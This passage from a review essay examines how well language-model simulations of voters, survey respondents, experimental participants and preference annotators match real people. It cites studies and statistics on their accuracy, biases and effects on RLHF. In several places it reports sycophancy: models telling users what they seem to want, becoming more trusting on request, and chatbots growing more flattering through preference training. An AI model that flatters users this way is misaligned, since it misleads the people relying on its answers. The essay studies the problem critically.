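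Polls also differ in quality. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared the final surveys of five organisations in six close Senate races. Their average errors on the margin ranged from 2.1 points, for the *New York Times* and Siena, to 7.15 points, for Emerson. These figures are not directly comparable with Verasight's, because they cover fewer races and polls taken closer to the vote, and because they are mean absolute errors, which are never larger than the RMSE on the same forecasts. Each organisation polled only four to six of the races, so some of the ranking is probably luck. But a simulation that matched the average poll would still be a poor substitute for the best polls.

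### Polling Without People

A second forecast of the midterms missed in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated voters for the House elections. They gave each persona a biography and memories of important events, and gave some personas news to read. The model then followed the stages that survey researchers say people go through to answer a question. The team used regression and poststratification to turn the answers into national and district estimates. Its members included Cerina and Duch, who had earlier preferred reading real people's tweets to simulating voters.

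The simulation predicted that the Democrats would win the national House vote by 18.7 points, while the polling average had them ahead by 8.7. The team regarded the difference as a sign of persistent leftward bias. It noted that the richer personas had at least moved the estimate towards the polls, compared with personas that had only demographic traits. Personas that had read news also favoured the Democrats by more than those that had not, though with substantial uncertainty.

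Democrats then won about 56% of the vote and Republicans 42%, a lead of about 14 points and the largest margin for either party in 50 years (Montanaro and Conley, 2026, *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years*). The simulation missed that lead by about 4.7 points and the polling average by about 5.3.

With the result rounded to whole percentages, the simulation and the polls were equally far off. But this is one number from one election, and the forecast came from a single week's simulation. A method that always leans left will look good in a year when the polls lean right. Still, the team had judged its forecast against the polls, and about half of the apparent error was in the polls themselves, so a simulation that matched them perfectly would have missed the result by 5 points.

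The two forecasts show why it is hard to correct a silicon sample for bias. In the same election, Verasight's forecast was too Republican by 5.7 points and Jonaitis and colleagues' was too Democratic by 4.7. The offices and the models' instructions differed, but a client could not have known in advance which way either forecast would lean. The midpoint between the Jonaitis forecast and the polling average was 13.7 points, almost exactly the actual lead. But a forecaster who now adopts averaging the two as a method is choosing it after seeing the result, and will need another election to test it.

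## Simulated participants in social science experiments

An election forecast has to estimate a level accurately, such as a party's share of the vote, while a researcher running an experiment usually wants to estimate a difference. In a typical survey experiment, a random half of the participants (the treatment arm) read a message, the other half (the control arm) do not, and everyone then answers the same question. The difference between the two average answers is the treatment effect. A simulation can be wrong about both averages and still right about the difference, so a model that is bad at estimating public opinion might be good at predicting the results of experiments.

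### When errors cancel

Suppose 40% of the control group supports a carbon tax, and 46% of the treatment group does after reading an argument for it. The table compares these invented results with those of two models.

| | Control arm | Treatment arm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 46% | 6 points |
| Model that is too keen on the tax | 52% | 58% | 6 points |
| Model that is also too easily persuaded | 52% | 66% | 14 points |

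If a model's error is *b*₀ in the control arm and *b*₁ in the treatment arm, its error in estimating the treatment effect is *b*₁ − *b*₀. A model that is 12 points too high in both arms gets the effect right. If the treatment raises the error from 12 points to 20, the model overstates the effect by 8 points.

Models may be too easily persuaded because of sycophancy, their tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) discuss this tendency and cite a trust game in which GPT-4, unlike human players, became more trusting when told that it needed to trust the other player. A persona may respond in the same way to an argument it has just read.

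Other errors hide real effects. According to *AI-generated survey data*, 99.96% of the simulated Democrats in Sun and colleagues' silicon sample voted for their party's candidate. No message could raise that figure noticeably, even one that would win over wavering Democrats in real life.

*When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models against data on 59,508 people in 62 countries and 11 interventions meant to change beliefs, actions or support for policies. The models could reproduce the pattern of people's answers and still get the effects of the interventions wrong. So a company that has checked its simulation against an opinion poll still doesn't know whether the simulation can predict a campaign's effects.

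### Seventy survey experiments

The best-known evidence for simulation concerns treatment effects. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *AI Forecasting*, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as Americans who had seen the material from each arm, and took the difference between the arms' average answers as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. Accuracy remained high for unpublished studies that could not have been in the model's training data, so leakage cannot explain the result.

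The version since published in *Nature* covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It found that simulated participants predicted the effects about as accurately as pooled human forecasts, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well. But GPT-4 estimated the effects at about twice their real size, as Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary on the paper.

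A model's predictions can correlate highly with real effects even when they exaggerate them. If four messages raise support by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is 1. A researcher could correct the predictions by halving them, but only if the model exaggerates by the same factor in every study.

Matching human forecasters is impressive for a cheap tool, but researchers run experiments because people's guesses about which message will work are often wrong. The *Nature* paper also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many interventions. The correlations were lower there, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. The megastudy results matter because a campaign or health department usually has to choose among several interventions with the same aim, which is the comparison a megastudy makes.

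Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, not what they say in a survey. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. Their method was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The 78% is less impressive if a reader could have guessed many of the results from the hypotheses, and the models may have been trained on some of these studies.

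### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried to predict both individual answers and averages. They built simulated twins from interviews with 1,052 Americans and tested the twins on 177 questions from the General Social Survey. The twins gave the same answer as the person they simulated 68.85% of the time, and the people repeated 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the twins' normalised accuracy of 0.85.

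The 85% figure is a normalised accuracy, not the share of answers the twins got right. It also doesn't measure how far they got from ignorance to perfect knowledge, because a method that knows nothing scores above zero. Picking answers at random would have been right 27% of the time, a normalised accuracy of 0.33. Twins that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71.

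A recent revision of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, allows a stricter comparison. Predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time. People repeated 79.5% of their own answers in this analysis, so even that method has a normalised accuracy of 0.75. Twins based on both interviews and survey answers were right 72.8% of the time, a normalised accuracy of 0.92. This closes about two-thirds of the gap between that method's accuracy and people's own consistency. This substantial gain shows that the twins captured something about individuals, though some of it was retrieval, since the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten.

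The gain did not extend to behaviour. In five economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger, the twins' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as predicting the average choice for everybody (0.28). Park and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to maximise earnings more often than people do, a tendency the interviews did not correct.

Normalised accuracy also does not measure treatment effects, which the team tested separately in five experiments. In the original paper, the effects among twins and humans had a correlation of 0.98. That figure depended heavily on one study with a reported human effect of 9.45, while the others were all 0.90 or less. Without that study, the correlation is about 0.75. In the revision, the largest human effect is 0.90 and the correlation for the best twins is 0.92. With only five studies, the usual 95%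 confidence interval for a correlation of 0.92 runs from about 0.2 to 0.99.

The twins' effects were also far too large. Park and colleagues measured them with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the arms' mean answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The median overstatement was 8.2-fold for twins with only demographic traits and 4.9-fold for the best twins. A model can inflate *d* by exaggerating the difference or by making participants' answers too alike. A half-point shift on a seven-point scale gives a *d* of 0.33 if the standard deviation is 1.5, but 1.0 if it is 0.5.

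In one of the five experiments, the humans showed no detectable effect (*d* = 0.04). Twins based on demographic traits and twins based on a short self-description both showed a statistically significant positive effect, while twins based on survey answers showed a significant negative one. Only the two sets of twins that included interviews matched the humans in showing no detectable effect. A researcher without the human data could not have known which of these results was correct.

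### Twins in new experiments

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, tested digital twins in 19 preregistered studies, many of them new or unpublished. They created each twin by giving GPT-4.1 a person's answers to 500 questions on topics including personality, thinking and economic preferences, then compared the twins with the people they simulated on 164 outcomes.

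The twins' accuracy, measured by how close their answers were to the real person's, was 0.748. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 4 when the person answers 5 misses by a sixth of the range and scores 0.83. Random answers scored 0.629, and personas with only demographic traits scored 0.746, so the hundreds of extra answers added only 0.002 on this measure.

The full set of answers did help the model tell people apart. On one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the correlation between simulated and human answers rose from 0.105 with demographic traits to 0.555 with the full set, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The average correlation over all outcomes was still only 0.20. Peng and colleagues note that Park's team reported higher correlations partly because it calculated them across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. A twin can score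 well on that measure just by matching the popular opinion on each question.

On average, the twins' mean answer to a question was about a third of a standard deviation from the human mean. Peng and colleagues calculate that a sample of about ten people would be equally accurate. Detailed information about individuals did not make these averages more accurate.

The study has since appeared in *Science Advances*. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* lists the distortions the study found, including stereotyping, excessive rationality and more optimism about technology than the humans had. In response, Park and colleagues checked whether their own twins resembled individuals or a generic person. Twins given only demographic traits agreed with a generic simulated person 75% of the time and with their own human 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and survey answers agreed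 with the generic person 64% of the time and with their own human 73% of the time.

Rich information therefore helped Park's twins much more than Peng's. The newer model may be part of the reason, but the questions also differed. Park's twins mostly answered questions about attitudes and circumstances, and a long interview offers many clues about those. Peng's twins reacted to unfamiliar situations, which is closer to what a participant in a new experiment does.

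Peng and colleagues cite an earlier study of the panel they used, in which twins predicted individual answers with 72% accuracy, or 88% as accurately as people's own repeated answers did. Those twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects tested, so accuracy on individual answers can be a poor guide to accuracy on experiments.

### The argument for simulation

Anthis and colleagues think researchers can solve such problems. Besides sycophancy, they list too little diversity, biased portrayals of groups, poor performance in new settings, and "alienness", in which a model produces humanlike answers through a nonhuman process. They argue that most studies have tried only a few available remedies. Researchers could give models richer information about people, train them on data from past experiments, or ask them to predict responses as an expert would instead of playing a role.

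Some of these remedies have since worked. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for new studies matched the distribution of human answers 36% better. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on their participants' responses, which reduced most of its distortions more than prompting Claude did. In the economic games, however, the trained model's choices went from too selfish to too generous.

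Anthis and colleagues make a modest claim for current systems, recommending simulation for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. They expect wider use to become possible as models improve, and Anthis told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements. There has been progress, but twins built on a much newer model still overstated effects almost fivefold.

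Critics object to assuming that a model that passes a test in one study will also work in a new one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model resembles people in one setting and then treat the model and people as interchangeable in a related setting. This works only if the model's errors are similar in both settings, and researchers can't check that without human data from the new setting. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that researchers should limit their claims to what current models can support, because models tend to produce an "average persona" with too little variety in behaviour.

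Anthis and colleagues describe a game that illustrates that last problem. Two players each name a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points, plus 20 more if their number is one below their opponent's. Human choices vary widely, with a median of 17, while language models almost always choose 19 or 20. An experiment on what makes people think further ahead would have almost no variation to study if models replaced the human participants.

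The unpublished studies in Hewitt's archive are evidence that success on one test can carry over quite far to other experiments. But they were text-based surveys of Americans, like most of the other studies in the archive. For other kinds of experiments, such as field experiments on ethnic discrimination or experiments in countries with less text online, the evidence is weaker or suggests that success does not carry over.

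In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) is baffled by the enthusiasm for silicon sampling but sees nothing wrong with using a model to predict a definite outcome. The result of a planned experiment is such an outcome, as long as someone runs it.

### From planning a study to replacing its participants

Choosing which experiments to run is the best-supported use of simulated participants, because it depends mainly on ranking effects correctly. Suppose a health department has 100 ideas for messages, of which 20 would work, and a simulation selects 45, including 15 that would work. Two-thirds of the selected ideas would fail, but the department could find 15 effective messages with 45 tests instead of the about 75 it would need if it chose ideas at random. It should also test some of the rejected ideas to learn what the simulation misses. The same ability can be abused. Bickley notes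 that GPT-4 could help someone find the posts most likely to put people off vaccination.

A researcher should not use simulated effects to decide how many participants to recruit. The number needed is proportional to 1/*d*², where *d* is the standardized effect size, so a researcher who relied on a simulation that doubled the effect would recruit only a quarter of the people required. Bisbee and colleagues' synthetic ratings would have misled survey planners in a similar way.

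The evidence for using simulated respondents to pilot questions is promising but more limited. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reports that GPT-4 predicted the overall pattern of answers to new questionnaires months before anyone had filled them in. Researchers could use such predictions to find questions that nearly everyone would answer the same way. Human pilots are still necessary to check whether people understand the questions, particularly because simulated respondents seldom give "no opinion" as an answer.

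Simulated pilots can also show what results a survey's readers will expect. Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, had five AI systems simulate their survey of 420 software developers in Silicon Valley. Among the real developers, 74% felt compelled to follow instructions that clashed with their values, and political centrists were the least concerned about ethical problems. The simulated data looked plausible, but none of the systems reproduced the survey's counterintuitive findings. The systems also made similar errors, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right. Miklian and colleagues suggest using simulation before or after fieldwork to identify the conventional wisdom about a group, which makes surprises in the human data easier to recognise.

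Filling in missing answers makes sense when a researcher knows a lot about each person but few people have answered the question. Peng and colleagues found that an ordinary machine-learning model needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation. With more answers, the ordinary model is probably the better choice. Researchers should not treat the filled-in answers as real ones, because the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and Bisbee and colleagues found that synthetic data could even reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) uses predictions to make estimates from human data more precise, not to replace the data.

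The evidence does not support replacing participants altogether, although some results seem to. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can achieve this by always picking the more popular life. If 70% of people prefer one life, such a model agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while two random people agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The model could help estimate what most people value, but it would not show who disagrees.

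Replacing human participants with simulated ones is most tempting when an experiment could harm people, such as by exposing them to dangerous misinformation. Ethics rules may then leave simulation as the only option, but they also prevent researchers from checking its results against the same experiment on people. Researchers can test the simulation against milder versions of the experiment, but a model that correctly predicts reactions to mild material may still be wrong about reactions to harmful material.

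## Simulated preferences in AI alignment

Researchers simulate survey respondents and experimental participants to learn about people. AI developers also simulate people to train chatbots, which learn how to behave partly from preference data, a record of which of two answers somebody liked better. Errors in simulated preferences change how a chatbot behaves towards everyone who uses it, whereas an error in a simulated poll gives its buyer a wrong figure.

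### From comparisons to behaviour

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes the standard procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read a prompt and two answers generated by a model, and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

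Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

This is the logistic function of the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model reverses the calculation, so if a fraction *p* of people choose A, the difference is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

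If A wins 60% of comparisons, the formula gives the same score gap whether six people in ten firmly prefer A or everybody is nearly indifferent and picks it slightly more often. An ordinary reward model also gives each answer a single score, which cannot show that one group wants A and another wants B.

### Replacing the people who compare

Some developers write principles, for example that an answer should not help anyone commit a crime, and have a language model pick which of two answers follows them better. Anthropic introduced a well-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022.

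Other researchers have tried to imitate human annotators, the people hired to make comparisons. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated annotators in *AlpacaFarm* to test training methods cheaply. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker.

Agreement was not enough, because GPT-4 on its own was too consistent. On a measure of how much annotators' choices vary, people scored 0.35 and GPT-4 scored 0.1. When Dubois and colleagues trained chatbots on human choices, pushing the reward too high eventually made the answers worse, because a reward model captures people's preferences imperfectly. This decline did not appear with GPT-4's choices, so a researcher would have concluded that much longer training was safe. They therefore used 13 simulated annotators, each prompted differently, and reversed a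 random quarter of their choices. The decline reappeared, and the simulation ranked training methods and existing models almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.98. But random reversals affect every subject equally, whereas people disagree much more about some subjects than others.

A third approach gives the annotators personas to represent different groups. In *PERSONA* (2024), Castricato, Lile and colleagues generated 1,586 personas from US census data and collected 317,200 pairs of feedback from them. Persona studies are often vague about whom the personas represent. Of the 63 reviewed in *Whose Personae?* (2025), 43% aimed at an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% explicitly discussed representativeness. Personas that a model invents can also be too alike. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment and Multi-Perspective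 Reasoning* (2026) found that purely synthetic profiles were concentrated in a few nationalities and demographic groups, while profiles grounded in real users' language were much more varied.

### Applying a rule and representing people

When a developer tells an AI judge to prefer the answer that quotes its source correctly, the judge is applying a rule. The developer can check its decisions against those of a careful reader, regardless of how many people care about quotations. If the developer instead tells the judge to prefer the answer that people would like better, it is estimating the opinion of a population and can be wrong in all the ways a silicon sample can.

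*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that an AI judge prefers an answer and the probability that people do. That definition suits the second task, but in the first task the judge may be right to differ from people, for instance when people prefer an answer that misquotes its source.

Many real instructions combine the two. For example, whether an answer breaks a rule against offensive remarks depends on both its text and who reads it. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' content-moderation decisions with those of people from different regions. When the models' profiles were based on three outside datasets, the models consistently agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. When the profiles and the people came from the same dataset,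 the pattern varied between models.

Even if a rule is applied perfectly, it still matters who chose it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that synthetic feedback lets the AI judge and whoever writes its prompt make important decisions that used to belong to the people who contribute data. A company may have good reasons to make those decisions itself, but it should not describe the result as what the public wants.

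### What happens to a 40% minority

Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer and 40% prefer a gentle one. A reward model trained on accurate preference data would learn a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If simulated annotators pick the blunt answer 95% of the time, the gap is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, about seven times as large. The reward model still correctly ranks the blunt answer higher, but it treats a mild preference as nearly unanimous. Simulated annotators could easily be this one-sided, as Sun and colleagues' simulated Democrats were.

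Training then enlarges the gap. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, in which training multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by e<sup>*β* × gap</sup>. A higher *β* means stronger training, because the penalty for departing from the chatbot's original behaviour is weaker. The table shows how often a chatbot that originally gave each answer half the time would give the gentle one after training.

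| Strength of training (*β*) | Trained on people's choices | Trained on simulated choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 12% | 0.00004% |

Strong training under-represents minority preferences even when the human data is accurate. *Diverse Preference Learning* likewise argues that RLHF vastly over-represents the majority when people's preferences conflict. Simulated annotators make the problem worse, because a gap seven times too large has the same effect as training seven times as strong.

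A developer who wants one answer for everybody may not mind an exaggerated gap, since the blunt answer wins in every row. But the exaggeration can change the winner when answers differ in more than one way. Suppose people prefer accurate answers to inaccurate ones by 75% to 25%, a gap of 1.10, and that the rewards for accuracy and bluntness add up. On human data, an accurate gentle answer beats an inaccurate blunt one by 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69. If the simulated annotators judge accuracy as people do but exaggerate the preference for bluntness, the inaccurate blunt answer wins by about 1.8. The ranking would be guaranteed to stay the same only if they exaggerated both preferences by the same factor.

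### Checking simulated preferences against people

Such errors are visible only in datasets that record who made each choice. PRISM, collected in 2023, contains 68,371 ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 people in 75 countries, linked to their demographic details and their own accounts of their values. It is more varied than most preference data, but over 40% of its participants came from the United States and Britain (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, *PLURAL*, 2026).

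Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of these people two years later for *PRISM-X*. Each talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, then ranked them. The researchers also had GPT-4o simulate the same participants from their profiles. In one version, GPT-4o did the ranking after reading the real person's conversations, and in the other, after holding its own conversations with the chatbots.

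| Way of predicting a person's favourite chatbot | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Simulated person, own conversations | 32.3% |
| Always naming the most popular chatbot | about 33% |
| Simulated person, reading the real conversations | 40.1% |
| The real person's separate ratings of the chatbots | 68.8% |

The third row is an estimate from the odds Kirk and colleagues report. Simulated people who held their own conversations therefore predicted an individual's favourite chatbot no better than naming the same chatbot for everyone would.

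Totals again looked much better, with the chatbots' overall popularity among simulated people correlating with their popularity among real people at 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the version of the simulation. But there were only four chatbots, and the version that read the real conversations reversed the top two. A developer could have used the simulation to discard the worst chatbot, but not to identify which users would be happier with a different one.

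The order in which the simulated people read the conversations also strongly influenced them. Those who held their own conversations ranked the first chatbot best 44.9% of the time, compared with 24.1% for real people, and the last chatbot best 7.2% of the time, compared with 28.6%. Kirk and colleagues recommend randomising the order, which keeps the bias from favouring one chatbot overall, but each judgement still depends heavily on position.

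When simulated people chose their own topics, they favoured familiar policy debates such as universal basic income. Only real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or recent events. Simulated people also flattered the chatbot more, and the chatbot responded by becoming less flattering. In real conversations, flattery by either side encouraged more from the other, which a developer who tested only with simulated users could miss.

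GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues used a simple prompting method. More information about each person might help. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed models up to eight earlier judgements by each of 32 trained annotators, in some cases with the annotator's spoken reasons, and had the models predict new judgements. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 points, and the reasons helped most. Records of how annotators had inspected the task on screen were cheaper to collect but often made the predictions worse. Some annotators were much harder to predict than others, and this difficulty was related to how often a person expressed no preference and how far their choices diverged from the consensus.

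### Differences by country, group and topic

Some preferences never enter the data because nobody offers people the answer they want. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as a religious or a secular reply to someone grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English answers of 21 language models almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

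When a model wrote four answers to the same request, only 15% of the sets on average included an answer that expressed traditional values. In the other sets, an annotator who wanted such an answer could not choose one, much as the German tweet count could not forecast votes for a party it had left out. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods could not learn these preferences even from PRISM. Telling a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the share from 15% to 60%. The team used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from real people for a new dataset, Community Alignment.

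*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently favoured the opinions of some demographic groups over those of others. Overall, though, how closely a reward model matched people's opinions depended more on the model than on the group.

Models are worse at simulating some groups than others. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers. A score of 0 means a model did no better than predicting an equal share for every option, and 100 means it matched the human answers perfectly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Across five leading models, scores fell by an average of 9.9 points when the models had to simulate people with a given level of religious practice, but by 1.2 points when they had to simulate men or women. These drops are probably larger than usual, because Hu and colleagues chose the questions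 on which groups differed most.

Demographic groups may differ little on some subjects. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people judged how someone should act in various situations, and their inclinations were similar across nationalities, ages and sexes. A simulation that ignored demographic traits would have done little harm there, though it would still have needed to reproduce the disagreement within each group.

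The most encouraging results come from a method that starts with real answers. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 respondents to an international values survey from each of 20 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into realistic requests, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that did not. The dataset, PLURAL, has about 500,000 examples. In a test on five countries, a simple program could identify a respondent's country from the synthetic examples 78% of the time, compared with 89% from the original answers and 20% by chance. The examples also preserved the variety within each country. Training on them brought a model's answers closer to independent measures of each country's values, with up to 27.7% less error than strong alternatives.

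The half-million examples still represent only 2,000 people, and a random sample of 100 people per country has a margin of error of about 10 points. Agarwal and colleagues also had 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compare the trained models with others, and they generally judged PLURAL's answers more typical of their country's values. But people may not want typical answers from a chatbot, and a model that had learned a country's reputation could do well on this test.

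### Whether preference training narrows a model

The models that simulate people have usually been through preference training themselves. If that training makes them favour one view, they may be poor at simulating people who hold another. Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and often includes preference training. Tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but made them worse where people were most divided. The correlation between the improvement and the amount of disagreement was −0.94. The comparison is imperfect because the team read probabilities directly from the untuned models but asked the tuned ones to state percentages. Overall, tuning helped, since the gain from following instructions outweighed the loss of variety.

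Dierking and colleagues tested the effect by training models on questions about everyday choices, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, and rewarding only answers that took one side. The models soon gave that side's answer to nearly every new question. They also became worse at taking the other side when told to, and usually could no longer identify which answer expressed it. By the end of training, one model, Llama 3.1, had almost entirely lost the ability to take either side on request.

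A little extra training in matching answers to viewpoints restored Llama's ability to take either side on more than 90% of new questions, while mostly keeping its trained default. The extra training resembled the test, which may have inflated the recovery. The original training was also far more one-sided than a commercial chatbot's, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but does not measure how much that mechanism has affected current products.

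Other evidence is mixed. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that current training methods reduce the range of a model's answers and its ability to adapt to examples, and offers a method that improves both. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers were worse at predicting how people would split when they disagreed widely. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that for most models the variety of arguments about values fell only slightly or hardly changed after alignment. It measured variety by how far the text could be compressed, but a model can word its arguments in many ways while nearly always reaching the same conclusion.

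Preference data may influence the tone of a model's answers as well as the opinions they express. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that in PRISM and another widely used dataset, the answers that people or AI judges preferred were more positive in tone than the ones they rejected. This could help explain a claim pollsters have heard, that simulated respondents cannot be made as negative as real ones, but the study did not test the link by retraining a model.

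Developers can correct the narrowing if they know what the spread of views should be. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a target split to the training, such as 60% blunt answers and 40% gentle ones, with a penalty for departing from it. If ordinary training would give 95% and 5%, the ideal result is a weighted geometric average of the two splits, which is 84% and 16% with equal weights. Developers still need a source for the target, and if it is supposed to represent the public, somebody has to survey people to find it.

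### Errors that no election exposes

Simulated preferences share several faults with the Twitter forecasts. The annotators, real or simulated, are often unlike the users. Developers choose the judge, its prompt and the personas, and can change them after seeing the result. The data may also measure something other than what developers claim. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), only 11.4% of people's explanations for choosing an answer mentioned agreement with their values, even though some of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. General quality mattered far more. Treating such choices as votes on values is similar to counting every mention of a party as support for it.

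Twitter forecasts could be checked against election results, which were independent of the tweets. The Pirate Party, for example, received 2.1% of the vote. No comparable event shows when a chatbot has learned the wrong preferences, and if simulated annotators also evaluate the finished chatbot, the evaluation may miss errors they introduced during training.

In one of Dubois and colleagues' results, training on the noisy simulated feedback greatly improved a chatbot according to simulated judges, but not according to people. The study measured how often the chatbot's answers beat those of a standard model. After the training, this rate rose from 37% to 47% when simulated judges compared the answers, but went from 44% to 43% when people did.

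Popularity with users is an imperfect substitute for an election. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people gave higher ratings to chatbots that flattered them, even after the team controlled for answer length. Training on people's preferences had also made the chatbots more flattering. A chatbot can therefore become more popular because of a trait its users might reject if they noticed it or saw its effects over several years.

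### The case for AI feedback

Defenders of AI feedback can reply that developers seldom have a representative sample of the public to replace. According to *Reflections and New Directions*, many preference judgements come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes employees of the developer. Dubois and colleagues used 16 crowdworkers, chosen from 34 because they agreed with the researchers' judgements more than 70% of the time. People are also inconsistent. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot a person ranked first was the one they had rated highest only 68.8% of the time.

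AI feedback is also much cheaper. In 2023, 1,000 comparisons cost Dubois and colleagues about $300 from people and $6 to $12 from models. Consistency has advantages too. Human judges preferred a chatbot trained on the consistent GPT-4 annotator to the standard model 50% of the time, compared with 43% for one trained on the noisier, more lifelike simulation and 55% for one trained on human choices. A developer might reasonably accept the five-point gap between GPT-4 and human feedback for the saving.

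An AI judge's greater consistency is a convincing reason to prefer it to human raters when the task is to apply a stated rule, because inconsistency is then an error. It is a weaker reason when the feedback is supposed to represent people, because random inconsistency largely averages out over thousands of comparisons, while a single judge's leanings affect every one of them. Sixteen crowdworkers also have shared leanings, so an AI judge may represent the public no worse than they do, but a developer can't infer what the public wants from either.

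Hu and colleagues found that tuned models lose accuracy on questions where people are divided. A developer with a limited budget could therefore pay for human choices on those questions and use AI feedback where people mostly agree. Finding the divided questions would take some human answers, because models are also unreliable at predicting disagreement.

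## Validation standards for each use

The researchers who exposed the failures of Twitter forecasting also proposed rules for future attempts. Most of these rules apply to synthetic respondents with little change. In 2026, statisticians and professional bodies added more. Nearly all of these newer rules require human data, but they differ on how much is enough and how accurate a simulation has to be.

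### From tweets to synthetic respondents

Metaxas and colleagues asked forecasters to finalize their algorithm before the election, correct for the difference between the people in the data and the electorate, and explain why the method should work. Gayo-Avello added that a method should repeatedly beat a realistic baseline.

A fixed algorithm for counting tweets specified the search terms, dates, parties and treatment of spam. Researchers who simulate survey respondents with a language model have to specify every choice, including the model version, the exact prompt and the treatment of refusals. One way to check for omissions is to have a second team follow the specification. Its results should differ from the first team's no more than the first team's own results differ from run to run.

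Hosted models complicate this check because the provider may change the model between the two attempts. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) suggest periodically rerunning a model on a fixed set of data. Researchers using synthetic respondents could rerun a few dozen old questions. If the answers have changed, the earlier validation no longer applies. Researchers can avoid the problem by storing an open-weight model on their own computers.

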